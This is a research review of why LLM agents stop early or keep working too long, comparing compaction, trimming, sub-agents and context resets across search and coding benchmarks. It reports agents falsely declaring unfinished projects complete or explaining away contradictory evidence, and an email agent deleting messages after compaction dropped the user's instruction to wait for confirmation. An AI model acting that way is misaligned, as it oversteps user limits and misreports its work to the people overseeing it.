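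The team tested four open models. GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0 and MiniMax-M2.5 have context windows of about 200,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 256,000. The team left out closed models because the analysis relied on the models' reasoning, which makers of closed models usually encrypt. The questions came from a 100-question sample of BrowseComp, xbench-DeepSearch and BrowseComp-Plus. The agents searched a fixed collection of documents for BrowseComp-Plus and the live web for the other two benchmarks. They could search, open pages and submit a final answer. The team ran each question five times with a limit of 100 turns, and the harness did not shorten the history.

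### Four endings

The researchers sorted the runs by how they ended, looking at the agent's last piece of reasoning as well as its answer.

An agent gives up when it states that it can't solve the problem and offers no clear answer. One question asked for the third-born of a group of siblings. Two of them had married into the same family, and a jealous partner had killed another sibling. The agent decided that this was a riddle from Instagram and TikTok, which it couldn't open, and wrote that it had exhausted its search options. The answer was the soul singer Bobby Womack.

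In an uncertain answer, the agent states its answer clearly but admits in its reasoning that something doesn't fit. Another question asked who in 2005 governed the state with the lowest population density in its country, which shares its state bird with another state and has a border of over 800 km with a neighbour. The agent answered Frank Murkowski of Alaska. It had noticed that Alaska meets only the first condition, but it blamed possible errors in the question, when the state was actually in India.

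When an agent answers confidently, it claims in its reasoning that everything fits. One agent, asked about a video game character's ability, began with "Perfect!", went through eight points, explained away the one that didn't match and named the wrong ability. In the fourth ending, the agent gives no answer because the run reaches the limit on turns or context.

A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned the labels by majority vote over five attempts. Its labels matched those of two researchers on 98.7% of the 300 runs they labelled themselves. The model and the researchers saw the correct answer to each question, and knowing that an answer was wrong could have inclined them to find doubt in the reasoning. The agreement rate wouldn't reveal this bias because both had the same information. The bias is probably small, since the labels still helped to pick out better runs when the team later hid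 the correct answers from the judge.

### How endings change with length

These are the endings on BrowseComp, as shares of each model's 500 runs:

| Model | Correct | Confident and wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 35.0% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% |

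Every BrowseComp run ended with an answer, so the agents themselves decided when to stop. They stopped fairly soon, after an average of 27.7 tool calls for GLM-4.7 and 21.7 for Qwen3.5. Depending on the model, 81% to 88% of the failed runs were inconclusive.

Xia and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply as the final length of the runs in tokens increased. Confident wrong answers were more common in short runs. Giving up and uncertain wrong answers increased rapidly with length and became the most common outcomes in long runs.

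This is evidence against the idea that agents falsely declare success as the window fills, at least in search, because agents that were sure of a wrong answer had mostly stopped early. However, a user who sees only the final answer might mistake an uncertain answer for a confident one. The agent that chose Alaska, for example, submitted only the name Frank H. Murkowski and left its doubts in the reasoning. Counting confident and uncertain answers together, MiniMax-M2.5 gave a clear but wrong answer in 58.8% of its BrowseComp runs. GLM-4.7 did so in 27.6%, because it more often admitted that it had failed.

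The other benchmarks only partly support the pattern. On xbench-DeepSearch, where GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 made fewer tool calls, the four models were confidently wrong in 23.4% to 27.0% of runs. On BrowseComp-Plus, those two models averaged only about 15 calls, but no model was confidently wrong in more than 2.9% of runs, so the kind of question evidently matters too.

Some of the relationship with length follows from how a search works. An agent stops when it finds an answer it believes, right or wrong, so the runs still going after 100,000 tokens are mostly those in which it hasn't found one. Suppose an agent always gave up after 40 steps without a believable answer, whatever the size of its window. All its longest runs would end in giving up, even though the amount of context played no part in the decision.

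### Difficulty or length

Hard questions also produce longer runs and more failures, so the researchers tried to separate difficulty from length. They first classed a question as easy for a model that solved it in four or five of five runs, medium if it solved two or three, and hard if it solved one or none. Inconclusive failures were common among the failed runs even on easy and medium questions, particularly on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. The researchers infer that agents may have stopped prematurely on questions they could solve.

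Five runs give only a rough measure of difficulty. A model with a 30% chance of solving a question will solve it at least twice in five attempts about 47% of the time, which would put a fairly hard question in the medium group. The easy group also contains few failures, because each question can contribute at most one.

Even with an exact measure of difficulty, success in one run wouldn't show that more searching could have saved another. Suppose a good query leads one run to the answer at step 5. In a second run on the same question, a poor query sends the agent after the wrong person, and it gives up at step 30. The early mistake makes the second run longer, with more failed searches and an inconclusive end. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) addresses a related problem for coding agents. A program that monitors the first 20,000 tokens of a run may predict failure only because the task is hard,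 so the paper examines whether the early steps distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

In their other analysis, Xia and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B read the reasoning at every step and decide whether the agent was struggling, meaning that its attempts kept failing or it was making no progress. A run's struggle score is the percentage of its steps labeled as struggling. The model's labels matched human labels on 91.4% of 198 steps. Inconclusive endings were generally more common in runs with higher struggle scores, even among runs of similar length, and in longer runs, even among runs with similar scores. This held for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp-Plus and broadly for all four models on BrowseComp.

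The score partly measures the outcome it is meant to explain. The judge's instructions count a step as struggling if the agent says it still can't find the answer, which is also what an agent says when it gives up. The final step alone can add 20 points to the score of a five-step run, but only 2 points to that of a 50-step run.

The score is also a percentage, so it doesn't hold the number of failures constant. At a score of 50%, a run of 10 steps contains 5 failed steps and a run of 40 contains 20. A sensible agent would be more likely to stop after 20 failures than after 5, even with unlimited context. The analysis therefore can't separate the effect of tokens from that of repeated failure.

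*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tried to separate the effect of tokens from that of steps, though it measured success rather than stopping. It tested agents on tasks of varying length, up to 32 steps, with the natural history, a compressed history or one padded with extra text. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the natural history, about 33% with padding and 50% with compression. The difference between the natural and padded histories was well within chance. Padding made agents less successful overall, but it didn't make them decline faster as tasks grew. If stopping follows the same pattern, the number of tokens in a search run may matter mainly because it reflects the number of steps.

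A better test would copy a run just before the agent gives up, remove the failed searches from one copy, and compare what the agent does next in each. The researchers' trials of shortened histories come closer to this test than their observations do, and most of those trials reduced inconclusive failures.

How the history describes the agent's progress can also affect when it stops. In one case from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), an agent looking for a school had found a candidate that matched two clues and contradicted two others. With its full history, it didn't accept the candidate and continued for 31 more actions. The benchmark then restarted the search from summaries of that history by twelve models. Starting from ten of the summaries, the agent mostly failed early, after 2 to 22 actions. Compaction had removed the doubt that kept the agent searching, along with much of the text. The two quickest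 submissions came from summaries that had the heading "Answer Identified" or explained away the contradictory clues.

### Telling agents to continue

Xia and colleagues also tried telling agents to keep searching. They prompted an agent whenever it gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer, up to twice per run. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive failures fell from 58.2% to 57.8%, a change of two runs in 500. Qwen3.5's fell from 53.4% to 53.0%. On the other two benchmarks, the rate changed by at most 0.2 points.

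The test conditions favoured prompting because the researchers used the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have, to decide which runs to prompt. A prompt could therefore never make an agent abandon a correct answer. Even so, almost none of the extra prompts produced a correct answer or even a confident one.

Cognition reported that reminders helped keep Sonnet 4.5 working, and Anthropic found that replying "continue" was enough to restart Fable 5. Those agents mostly had work left that they knew how to do. A coding agent that stops with three files untouched can open the next file, but a search agent that has run out of ideas needs a new one, which a prompt to continue doesn't supply. Cognition's reminders were also in the prompt before the agent decided to stop, while the search agents had already written that they couldn't find the answer. The models were different too, so the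 results don't necessarily conflict.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a harness that made new attempts, though it also changed other things. Their plain search agents stopped early when the prompt contained only the latest tool result, so early stopping doesn't require a long record of results.

Giving up can be the right decision if further searching would only use more tokens. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a policy that stopped a run as soon as the model predicted that it couldn't finish the task. This saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but also had the highest rate of stopping runs that would have succeeded, at 6.6%. Whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on the value of a solved task. Judging whether agents were right to give up also requires an estimate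 of how many would have succeeded, not just a count of how many stopped.

### Coding agents that stop too soon

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the findings on search agents may not apply to software work, but failed runs tend to be longer there too. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) cites earlier work in which failed runs on the programming benchmark SWE-bench were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent, and it found the same pattern across the agents it examined. Task difficulty therefore also confounds comparisons of long and short coding runs.

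*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) provides the most direct counts of premature finishing in coding. Each of its 104 tasks gives an agent an empty folder and a written specification, averaging about 18,800 tokens, for a complete Python library. The agent can take any number of turns. The paper counts a run as terminated early if the agent declares itself finished in fewer than 100 turns, and separately counts runs in which the agent never declares itself finished.

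| Model | Average turns | Finished before turn 100 | Never declared finished | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 180.7 | 0% | 1.9% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 70.2 | 49.0% | 46.2% | 13.8% |

Qwen3 often claimed to have finished when its library was far from complete, but its context window was probably not close to full. According to the researchers, 180 turns add about 90,000 tokens of conversation. At that rate, a 70-turn run and its specification would take up about 54,000 tokens, or just over 100,000 with the largest amount of code they mention. They put the windows of most models other than Claude and Gemini at around 256,000 tokens.

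GPT-5 tended to stop and wait for guidance, for instance by asking whether it should proceed. If no one is there to reply, the session ends, as it does when Fable 5 asks for permission it already has.

The cutoff of 100 turns is arbitrary, and an agent might legitimately finish one of the smaller libraries sooner. The researchers also credit Claude's better scores partly to its window of up to a million tokens, but they compared different models, so the window may not be the cause. They don't report how full the context was when agents stopped.

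An agent can leave work unfinished without choosing to stop. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four open models on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the harness did nothing to manage the history, the context overflowed in 78.7% of the SWE-bench runs with the smallest window and in 8.7% with the largest. Counting only unfinished tasks in these data would show a strong link between window size and early endings, even though the harness had ended the runs.

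Fan and colleagues also tested the effect of a written plan, in a setup where the harness kept the context from overflowing. The agent kept a list of its tasks, and the harness added the current list to the model's input at every turn. Without the plan, the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, ended 68.6% of its SWE-bench runs before editing any file. With it, the share fell to 27.8%, and the success rate rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. However, the harness also ends runs that repeat the same failing call eight times, so the agent may not have chosen to stop in all of the runs that ended early. With the plan, the share of runs without an edit rose for two of the three larger models and fell slightly for the third. The plan resembles Cognition's repeated reminders, but Cognition's report doesn't include a comparison.

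### Coding agents that carry on after the fix

On smaller repair tasks, agents often have the opposite problem and keep working after they have a correct fix. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the agent's code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. They recorded the step at which a correct fix first existed and how many steps the agent took after that. The table gives their medians on SWE-bench Verified.

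| Model | Step of first correct fix | Steps after the fix | Share of run after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

Agents spent about half or more of these later steps on checks such as running tests. They couldn't see the hidden tests, so some checking was necessary. But in 1% to 8% of runs that reached a correct fix, later edits broke it and the run failed.

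For Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, the context grew by a median of 28% to 78% between the first correct fix and the end, depending on the model and benchmark. The agents evidently kept working as their history grew. But these figures come from solved runs, and Qwen3-Coder solved only 43.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Any task where the agent quit before it had a fix would be among the other 56.2%, where the measure doesn't apply. Cim and colleagues also didn't compare the same runs with longer and shorter histories, so their results don't show whether a long history reduces checking in agents as it did in Rodionov's single problems.

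An agent may also stop earlier with a fuller window because the added text has saved it some searching, which isn't a fault. In *Context Has a Price* (2026), agents that received a package of relevant code submitted their work after an average of 20.4 steps, compared with 28.1 steps without it. Random code of the same length did not reduce their exploration. The reduction from relevant code was much smaller in a second agent framework, so it depends partly on the framework.

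### A warning that space is short

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) reports what current models do when they are warned that they are close to the context limit. The experiment used NVIDIA's agent harness on document research and machine learning tasks. The harness displayed how much of the context was in use, gave the model a command for replacing parts of its history with a summary, and sent a warning when the context approached its limit.

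With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and returned an answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their history. Opus 5.5 could have continued, so its answers count as early wrap-up wherever work remained, but the researchers don't report how often that happened. With a small budget, Opus scored lower when it had to manage its own context than when the harness compacted the history automatically, which suggests that at least some answers came too soon. It may also have been unfamiliar with the compaction command, which it used in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other models.

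The harness normally included an instruction to consider compacting only after using 85% of the budget. When Devoto and colleagues removed this instruction at a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3's median first compaction moved from about 84% of the budget to 29%. Opus 5.5 had almost never compacted with the instruction, but without it the model compacted regularly, starting at a median of 16%. The researchers call this context anxiety, although an agent that compacts its history early goes on working. Compacting early can still lower its score. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction.

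## Trials of compaction, trimming and sub-agents

Prompting search agents to continue barely changed how their runs ended, but shortening their histories had a large effect. Xia and colleagues tried compaction, trimming and sub-agents, which work on part of a task in their own context windows. Almost every method made inconclusive failures less common, but many runs hit the turn limit instead.

### How compaction runs

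Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that runs on the company's servers, so the harness needs no summarising code. Once a developer turns it on, it works in four steps:

1. The server checks whether the input exceeds a threshold, which is 150,000 tokens by default and can't be lower than 50,000.
2. If it does, Claude writes a summary of the conversation.
3. The server puts the summary in a marked block at the start of the reply.
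4. Claude continues the task from the summary in the same reply.

On later requests, the server drops every message before that block. The system prompt remains because it is separate from the messages. The user's original request is a message, so the agent sees it again only if the summary repeats it.

In a sample usage report from Anthropic, Claude reads 180,000 tokens, writes a 3,500-token summary and continues with 23,000 tokens of input. The example session would pass the default threshold at step 44, with 152,000 tokens of history. A summary of the same length would leave it with 23,500 tokens, including its instructions, and it would pass the threshold again 43 steps later. The default threshold is only 15% of a million-token window.

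The default prompt asks Claude for a summary that lets it continue the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention restrictions set by the user. Developers can write their own prompt, which replaces the default completely. They can also have the server pause after the summary so the harness can put recent messages back word for word.

Anthropic's *Context editing* gives a longer prompt for harnesses that compact the history themselves with Anthropic's programming library. The prompt first tells the model that it has "not yet completed" the task, then asks it to summarize the user's constraints, failed approaches and remaining steps. An agent that starts from such a summary should be less likely to think the work is done, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't compare how agents behave under the two prompts.

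A newer version lets the developer decide when to compact, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends it wherever it is available. The harness requests the summary, can keep recent turns word for word, and can let the agent continue working while the server prepares the summary. According to AWS's *Compaction*, which documents the feature for Amazon's cloud service, the model named in the request writes the summary. Docker instead lets developers have a cheaper model write it. If that model has a smaller window, Docker's harness compacts earlier so that the whole history still fits.

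OpenAI returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that people aren't meant to read, so a developer whose agent stops early after compaction can't check whether the summary described the work as finished.

### How trimming runs

Anthropic's trimming feature starts at 100,000 tokens by default. It clears the oldest tool results and keeps the three most recent. The example session would pass that threshold at step 27, with 101,000 tokens. If each result accounted for 2,500 of a step's 3,000 tokens, clearing 24 results would free about 60,000 tokens. The agent would still have its own messages and the user's request.

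Clearing loses the savings from caching, so developers can set a minimum amount to clear each time. Docker can also shorten a single oversized result by cutting out its middle, since the beginning and end are usually the most informative.

### Seven methods on the same searches

Xia and colleagues tested three triggers for compaction, three forms of trimming and one arrangement of sub-agents:

- **Compaction by length** summarises the history when it reaches a token threshold.
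- **Compaction by turns** summarises it after every 10 turns.
- **Compaction by struggle** summarises it when the struggle score over the last 10 turns reaches 50%.
- **Discard all** deletes every tool result except the last when the history reaches the token threshold.
- **Keep latest** retains the three most recent turns in full and deletes older tool results.
- **Keep latest with summary** does the same and also summarises the history at the token threshold.
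- **Sub-agents** carry out tasks that the main agent assigns and return only a summary of the outcome.

The threshold was 32,000 tokens on BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch and 96,000 on BrowseComp-Plus. These are an eighth and three-eighths of Qwen3.5's 256,000-token window. The researchers kept the limit of 100 turns and again ran each question five times.

These are the results for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp. The column for confident wrong answers is 100% minus the other three outcomes.

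| Method | Correct | Inconclusive failure | Confident and wrong | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% | 0% | 21.7 |
| Compaction by length | 46.6% | 2.4% | 13.0% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Compaction by turns | 46.6% | 1.8% | 13.2% | 38.4% | 53.7 |
| Compaction by struggle | 45.8% | 4.6% | 12.6% | 37.0% | 53.4 |
| Discard all | 44.6% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 17.0% | 40.8 |
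| Keep latest | 43.8% | 33.8% | 18.2% | 4.2% | 40.5 |
| Keep latest with summary | 48.2% | 16.2% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 46.8 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

Compaction by length almost eliminated inconclusive failures, which fell by 51 percentage points. Correct answers rose by 11.6 points, confident wrong answers by 1.4 points and runs without an answer by 38 points. So in about three-quarters of the eliminated failures, the agent searched until it reached the turn limit instead of giving up.

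The agent still found a third more correct answers, but it made about 124 tool calls per correct answer, up from 62 with the full history. The researchers didn't test a higher limit, so it is unclear whether the unanswered runs needed more turns or would never have succeeded. A user may prefer no answer to a wrong one, but a run that reaches the limit also returns none of the partial findings that an agent might report when it gives up.

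Xia and colleagues attribute the results to the number of failed searches in the agent's history. A shorter history contains fewer, so the agent is less inclined to conclude that it has tried everything. The weaker effect of trimming fits this explanation, because deleting tool results leaves the agent's own remarks about its failures in place. A summary may also help by listing next steps, and the trial doesn't separate this effect from that of removing failures. However, prompts to continue did almost nothing when the failures were still in the context, so encouragement alone probably doesn't explain the results.

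Trimming also raised the share of runs in which Qwen3.5 was confidently wrong from 11.6% to between 18% and 19%, possibly because the agent could no longer see the page that contradicted its answer. Some summaries in *CompAct-Bench* similarly removed the doubt that had kept an agent searching. Longer searches also turn up more wrong answers that look plausible, which could explain the rise.

On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3.5 gained little accuracy from giving up less often. Compaction by length cut its inconclusive failures from 23.6% to 0.9%, but accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 74.5%, and tool calls rose from 14.8 to 68.8. With compaction by turns, 20.9% of runs still ended inconclusively, yet accuracy was slightly higher, at 76.2%, and the runs used 26.2 calls. The rate of giving up is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy when comparing remedies.

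### When to compact

The researchers also varied the length threshold for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp:

| Threshold | Correct | Inconclusive failure | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| 48,000 tokens | 45.2% | 7.2% | 26.4% | 50.6 |
| 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 41.7 |

Compacting at a lower threshold led to more searching and fewer inconclusive failures, but the differences in accuracy were within the variation between runs. Compacting at 64,000 tokens had nearly the same accuracy as compacting at 32,000 and used 28% fewer tool calls. Discarding all tool results produced the same pattern, and inconclusive failures rose from 19.4% at the lowest threshold to 41.2% at the highest.

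Even 64,000 tokens is only a quarter of Qwen3.5's window. Docker's default threshold of 90% would be about 230,000 tokens, so the harness would never compact a run in which the agent gave up before then. For search agents, the threshold has to be low enough to trigger compaction before the agent gives up.

### Which method suits which model

Qwen3.5 did best with sub-agents, averaging 64.9% correct over the three benchmarks, compared with 54.4% with the full history. GLM-5.0, tested only on BrowseComp, also did best with sub-agents, scoring 60.0%, compared with 54.2% for trimming with a summary and 44.6% with the full history.

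For GLM-4.7, sub-agents scored lowest overall of the seven methods, at 57.5%, though still higher than keeping the full history, at 51.8%. Compaction by length, compaction by struggle and trimming with a summary all scored between 60.2% and 60.4%. Of these three, the researchers recommend trimming with a summary because it needs fewer tool calls.

They conclude that sub-agents suit models with strong agentic ability. This is plausible, since the main agent has to decide when to delegate and what to ask for, which a weaker model may do badly. But they tested only three models, and GLM-4.7 trailed Qwen3.5 by only 2.6 points when both kept their full histories. Some other difference between the models could explain the result. Anthropic's finding that compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5 is another reason not to expect one remedy to work for every model.

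### Discarding runs that gave up

An operator can also let agents give up and then discard those runs. Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times with the full history and had a language model that could not see the correct answers label how each run ended. They discarded runs that ended in giving up or in an uncertain answer, then chose an answer from the rest by majority vote, fewest turns or shortest history. If no confident answer remained, they chose from all eight runs.

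Discarding those runs raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the model and selection method. With majority voting, Qwen3.5 rose from 64.9% to 69.4% and GLM-4.7 from 64.0% to 66.6%.

On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 answered 35.0% of questions correctly in one run, 52.7% by majority vote over eight unfiltered runs, and 62.3% with filtering, so most of the gain came from repetition. Eight runs use about 174 tool calls per question, three times as many as one run with sub-agents. With equal numbers of tool calls, the best form of context management beat repeated plain runs on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. Plain runs matched or beat it on xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often.

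The filter works because agents that express doubt are more likely to be wrong. On BrowseComp, 77.9% of the Qwen3.5 runs labelled confident were correct, compared with 35.0% of all its runs. The label is less reliable on BrowseComp-Plus, where about a fifth of the correct answers came from runs that the filter would discard, though this matters less when seven other runs are available. A harness that compacts so aggressively that agents never give up loses some of this information.

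### What summaries leave out

After compaction, an agent can continue a task without knowing the conditions attached to it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied "side constraints", or instructions about how to do a task, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm." They wrote 15 constraints and inserted each into 50 long histories from each of three settings (chat, tool use and web research). They then compacted the histories and had a language model check whether each summary still contained the constraint.

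The compactors kept 17% of the constraints on average. That understates how many constraints the summaries kept, because two of the methods didn't use a language model to write a summary and kept none. One of these just retained the last five turns. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. The inserted constraints had little to do with the surrounding text, so a summariser might reasonably have treated them as unimportant. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 requirements that the researchers found in real software issues.

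Retention was about 90% in one setting when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and it fell as the history grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so a longer history had to fit into the same space. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) likewise found that summary length changed little with history length in four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, and that the length and content of summaries became less stable as histories grew.

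Compacting earlier would keep more at each compaction but would require more compactions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that each summary is the agent's only record of the older history and the source for the next summary. A requirement missing from one summary can't return in the next unless it exists somewhere else, such as in a file. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the compacted context alone doesn't reveal errors, so the agent can't detect the loss either.

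To preserve the user's constraints, Wang and colleagues added a separate step that extracts them from the history and appends them to the summary. This kept over 90% of the constraints in all three settings. Asking the ordinary summariser to pay attention to constraints helped less, and retention was still below 40% on the chat histories.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) infers from such results that constraints are lost because the history is rewritten, not because it is shortened. It cites a comparison in which agents solved as many programming tasks when placeholders replaced old tool results as they did with summarising. But solving a task doesn't show that the agent kept to its constraints, and Wang's method of retaining only the last five turns rewrote nothing and still lost every constraint in the early messages. Whether the user's messages survive matters more.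 Placeholders leave them intact, but a summary or an age cut-off may not.

### Behaviour before and after compaction

Wang and colleagues also tested what agents do after a constraint disappears. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens and then sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that didn't authorise any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

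The message to continue came only after compaction, so it may account for part of the change. The agent also deleted emails more often when the summary had dropped the constraint, in 28 of 75 sessions (37%), compared with two of 25 when the summary had kept it. When the researchers repeated the constraint after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

This is the reverse of early wrap-up. Like the search agents that used up their turns, the agent carried on after compaction, but it should have stopped to ask. A harness that compacts the history to keep agents from quitting might therefore also remove good reasons to stop.

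Compaction can also make an agent stop too soon if the summary presents a doubtful result as settled, as in *CompAct-Bench*. None of these trials measures how often this happens in ordinary sessions. Xia's figures suggest it was rare in their compaction trials at 32,000 tokens. On BrowseComp with compaction by length, confident wrong answers rose by less than two points for Qwen3.5 and not at all for GLM-4.7. At 48,000 tokens, however, confident wrong answers made up the remaining 21.2% for Qwen3.5, nearly twice the rate with the full history.

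Agents may also change their behaviour just before a compaction if the harness announces it. When Anthropic's trimming runs alongside its memory tool, which stores notes in files, Claude receives an automatic warning to save important information as the context nears the trimming threshold. *Compaction*, the documentation for an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a similar warning. Both warnings are sensible ways to limit what an agent loses, but the agent also learns from them that space is short. In the trial by Devoto and colleagues, Opus 5.5 mostly answered instead of compacting when it received such a warning, so a request for notes should probably include an assurance that the session will continue. Neither Anthropic's documentation nor UK AISI's reports whether the warning leads agents to stop.

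### Coding agents

Trials of compaction in long coding sessions have measured scores and the loss of instructions, but not how often agents stop early. The most extensive, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), compared five compaction methods on three benchmarks, using four models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. The benchmarks required agents to reproduce research papers, rebuild a program without seeing its source code, or train a small language model. The compaction threshold ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

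The compaction threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models had 15 to 28 compactions per run. The trial covered three papers, with two runs of each, so each score is based on at most six runs.

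None of the other methods beat the ordinary summary, including clearing old tool results and saving the full history to a file the agent could consult. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with the saved file, 0.24 against 0.38. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarising cut GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't lower the other two models' scores. As with sub-agents in search, a method's effect may depend on the model.

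Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes, no user adds instructions, and the agent can reread its work from disk after a compaction. But *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* describes coding agents that use extra tokens and time to re-establish what they had just learned, because the summary compresses the most recent work as heavily as the rest.

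Rules that exist only in the conversation are more likely to be lost in compaction. The rebuilding task prohibited copying the original program, using the internet and submitting anything derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and about two were missing after ten compactions. In recorded sessions with real users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

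If a reminder to finish the whole task before stopping is in an early message, compaction is likely to remove it just when the agent needs it in a long session. Keeping the reminder in the system prompt, or adding it again after every compaction, avoids this.

The scores can't show whether compaction prevents early wrap-up in coding, because Salle and colleagues calculated them only for runs that produced a valid submission. An agent that quit before it had one would not lower the score. The team recorded failed runs separately, but a run could also fail because of a crash or a time limit.

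Discarding the history helped search agents try again, but results from search may not carry over to coding. A search agent's history is mostly dead ends, while a coding agent's includes decisions it still needs. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower on the paper task when its history was discarded more often, but no one has shown that this changed when the agent stopped.

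## Handoff notes and fresh sessions

Compaction alone couldn't keep Sonnet 4.5 from rushing to finish, so Anthropic used context resets, in which a new agent continues from a handoff note. But a new agent that misjudges the state of a project can also stop too soon.

### How a reset works

A reset usually takes five steps:

1. The harness decides to end the session, either because the history has reached a set length or because the agent has finished one piece of work.
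2. The agent saves its work in a state that another agent can use and writes the handoff note.
3. The harness closes the session and drops the history.
4. The harness starts a new agent with an empty window and gives it the instructions and the note.
5. The new agent reads the note, checks it against the project files and continues.

If the harness reset the example session after step 50, the new agent would start with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions. A 2,000-token note and three steps spent reading files and starting the program would bring its context to 31,000 tokens. Compacting the old agent's history to a 10,000-token summary would leave its context at 30,000 tokens, so the reset wouldn't free more room than compaction.

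Anthropic chose resets for another reason. *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports that a reset gives the agent a clean slate, which compaction doesn't, and so addresses both the rush to finish and the loss of coherence in long sessions.

It isn't obvious why a reset would reduce early wrap-up more than compaction does. A model keeps no memory between requests, and in both cases the same model reads a short text about earlier work, so the difference must come from that text. A compaction summary, or the recent messages that some harnesses keep beside it, could carry over remarks about running out of context. After a reset, the model reads instructions that a developer wrote for the start of a session, and files that the old agent updated as it worked. If this explanation is right, a careless handoff note could make the new agent wrap up early too. Anthropic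 reported no test of this explanation.

Anthropic found that resets add complexity, tokens and time to a run. Each new agent has to read the notes and find its way around the project again. In *autonomous coding*, a third-party software package that follows Anthropic's pattern, the first session writes a list of 200 test cases, and each later session takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, the 200 later sessions would take between 17 and 50 hours, and three orientation steps in each would add up to 600 steps.

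The engineer dropped the resets after Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early. An audience member at Prabaker and Wilson's talk proposed fixed context thresholds beyond which a model gets worse, but the two didn't endorse them. Wilson said that the choice between fresh sessions and one continuous session should depend on the use case and on evaluations. Prabaker still thought resets were useful in some cases, though he hoped that better models would let him remove them.

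### The November 2025 harness

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a November 2025 post from Anthropic, describes an earlier harness built around fresh sessions. Anthropic's engineers compared the problem to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. They had seen Claude fail in two ways when given only a short request, such as to build a clone of Anthropic's chat site.

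Claude often tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic program to work again. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that some features were built and declare the whole job done.

A session that had just started had most of its context window free, so a token limit probably wasn't making it hurry. But it had no reliable record of the remaining work, so resets can replace one cause of early wrap-up with another. If each of 200 sessions had a 1% chance of wrongly declaring the project finished, and the harness accepted every such declaration, only about 13% of projects would get through all 200 sessions.

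Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 as an example of falling short in this setting, although it later credited that model with largely ending context anxiety. A model can evidently stop rushing near the token limit and still misjudge whether a project is complete.

The harness gives the first session a different prompt from the rest. That session prepares the project for the others and leaves four things behind:

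- a script that starts the program
- a list of every feature the program needs
- a progress file in which each agent records what it has done
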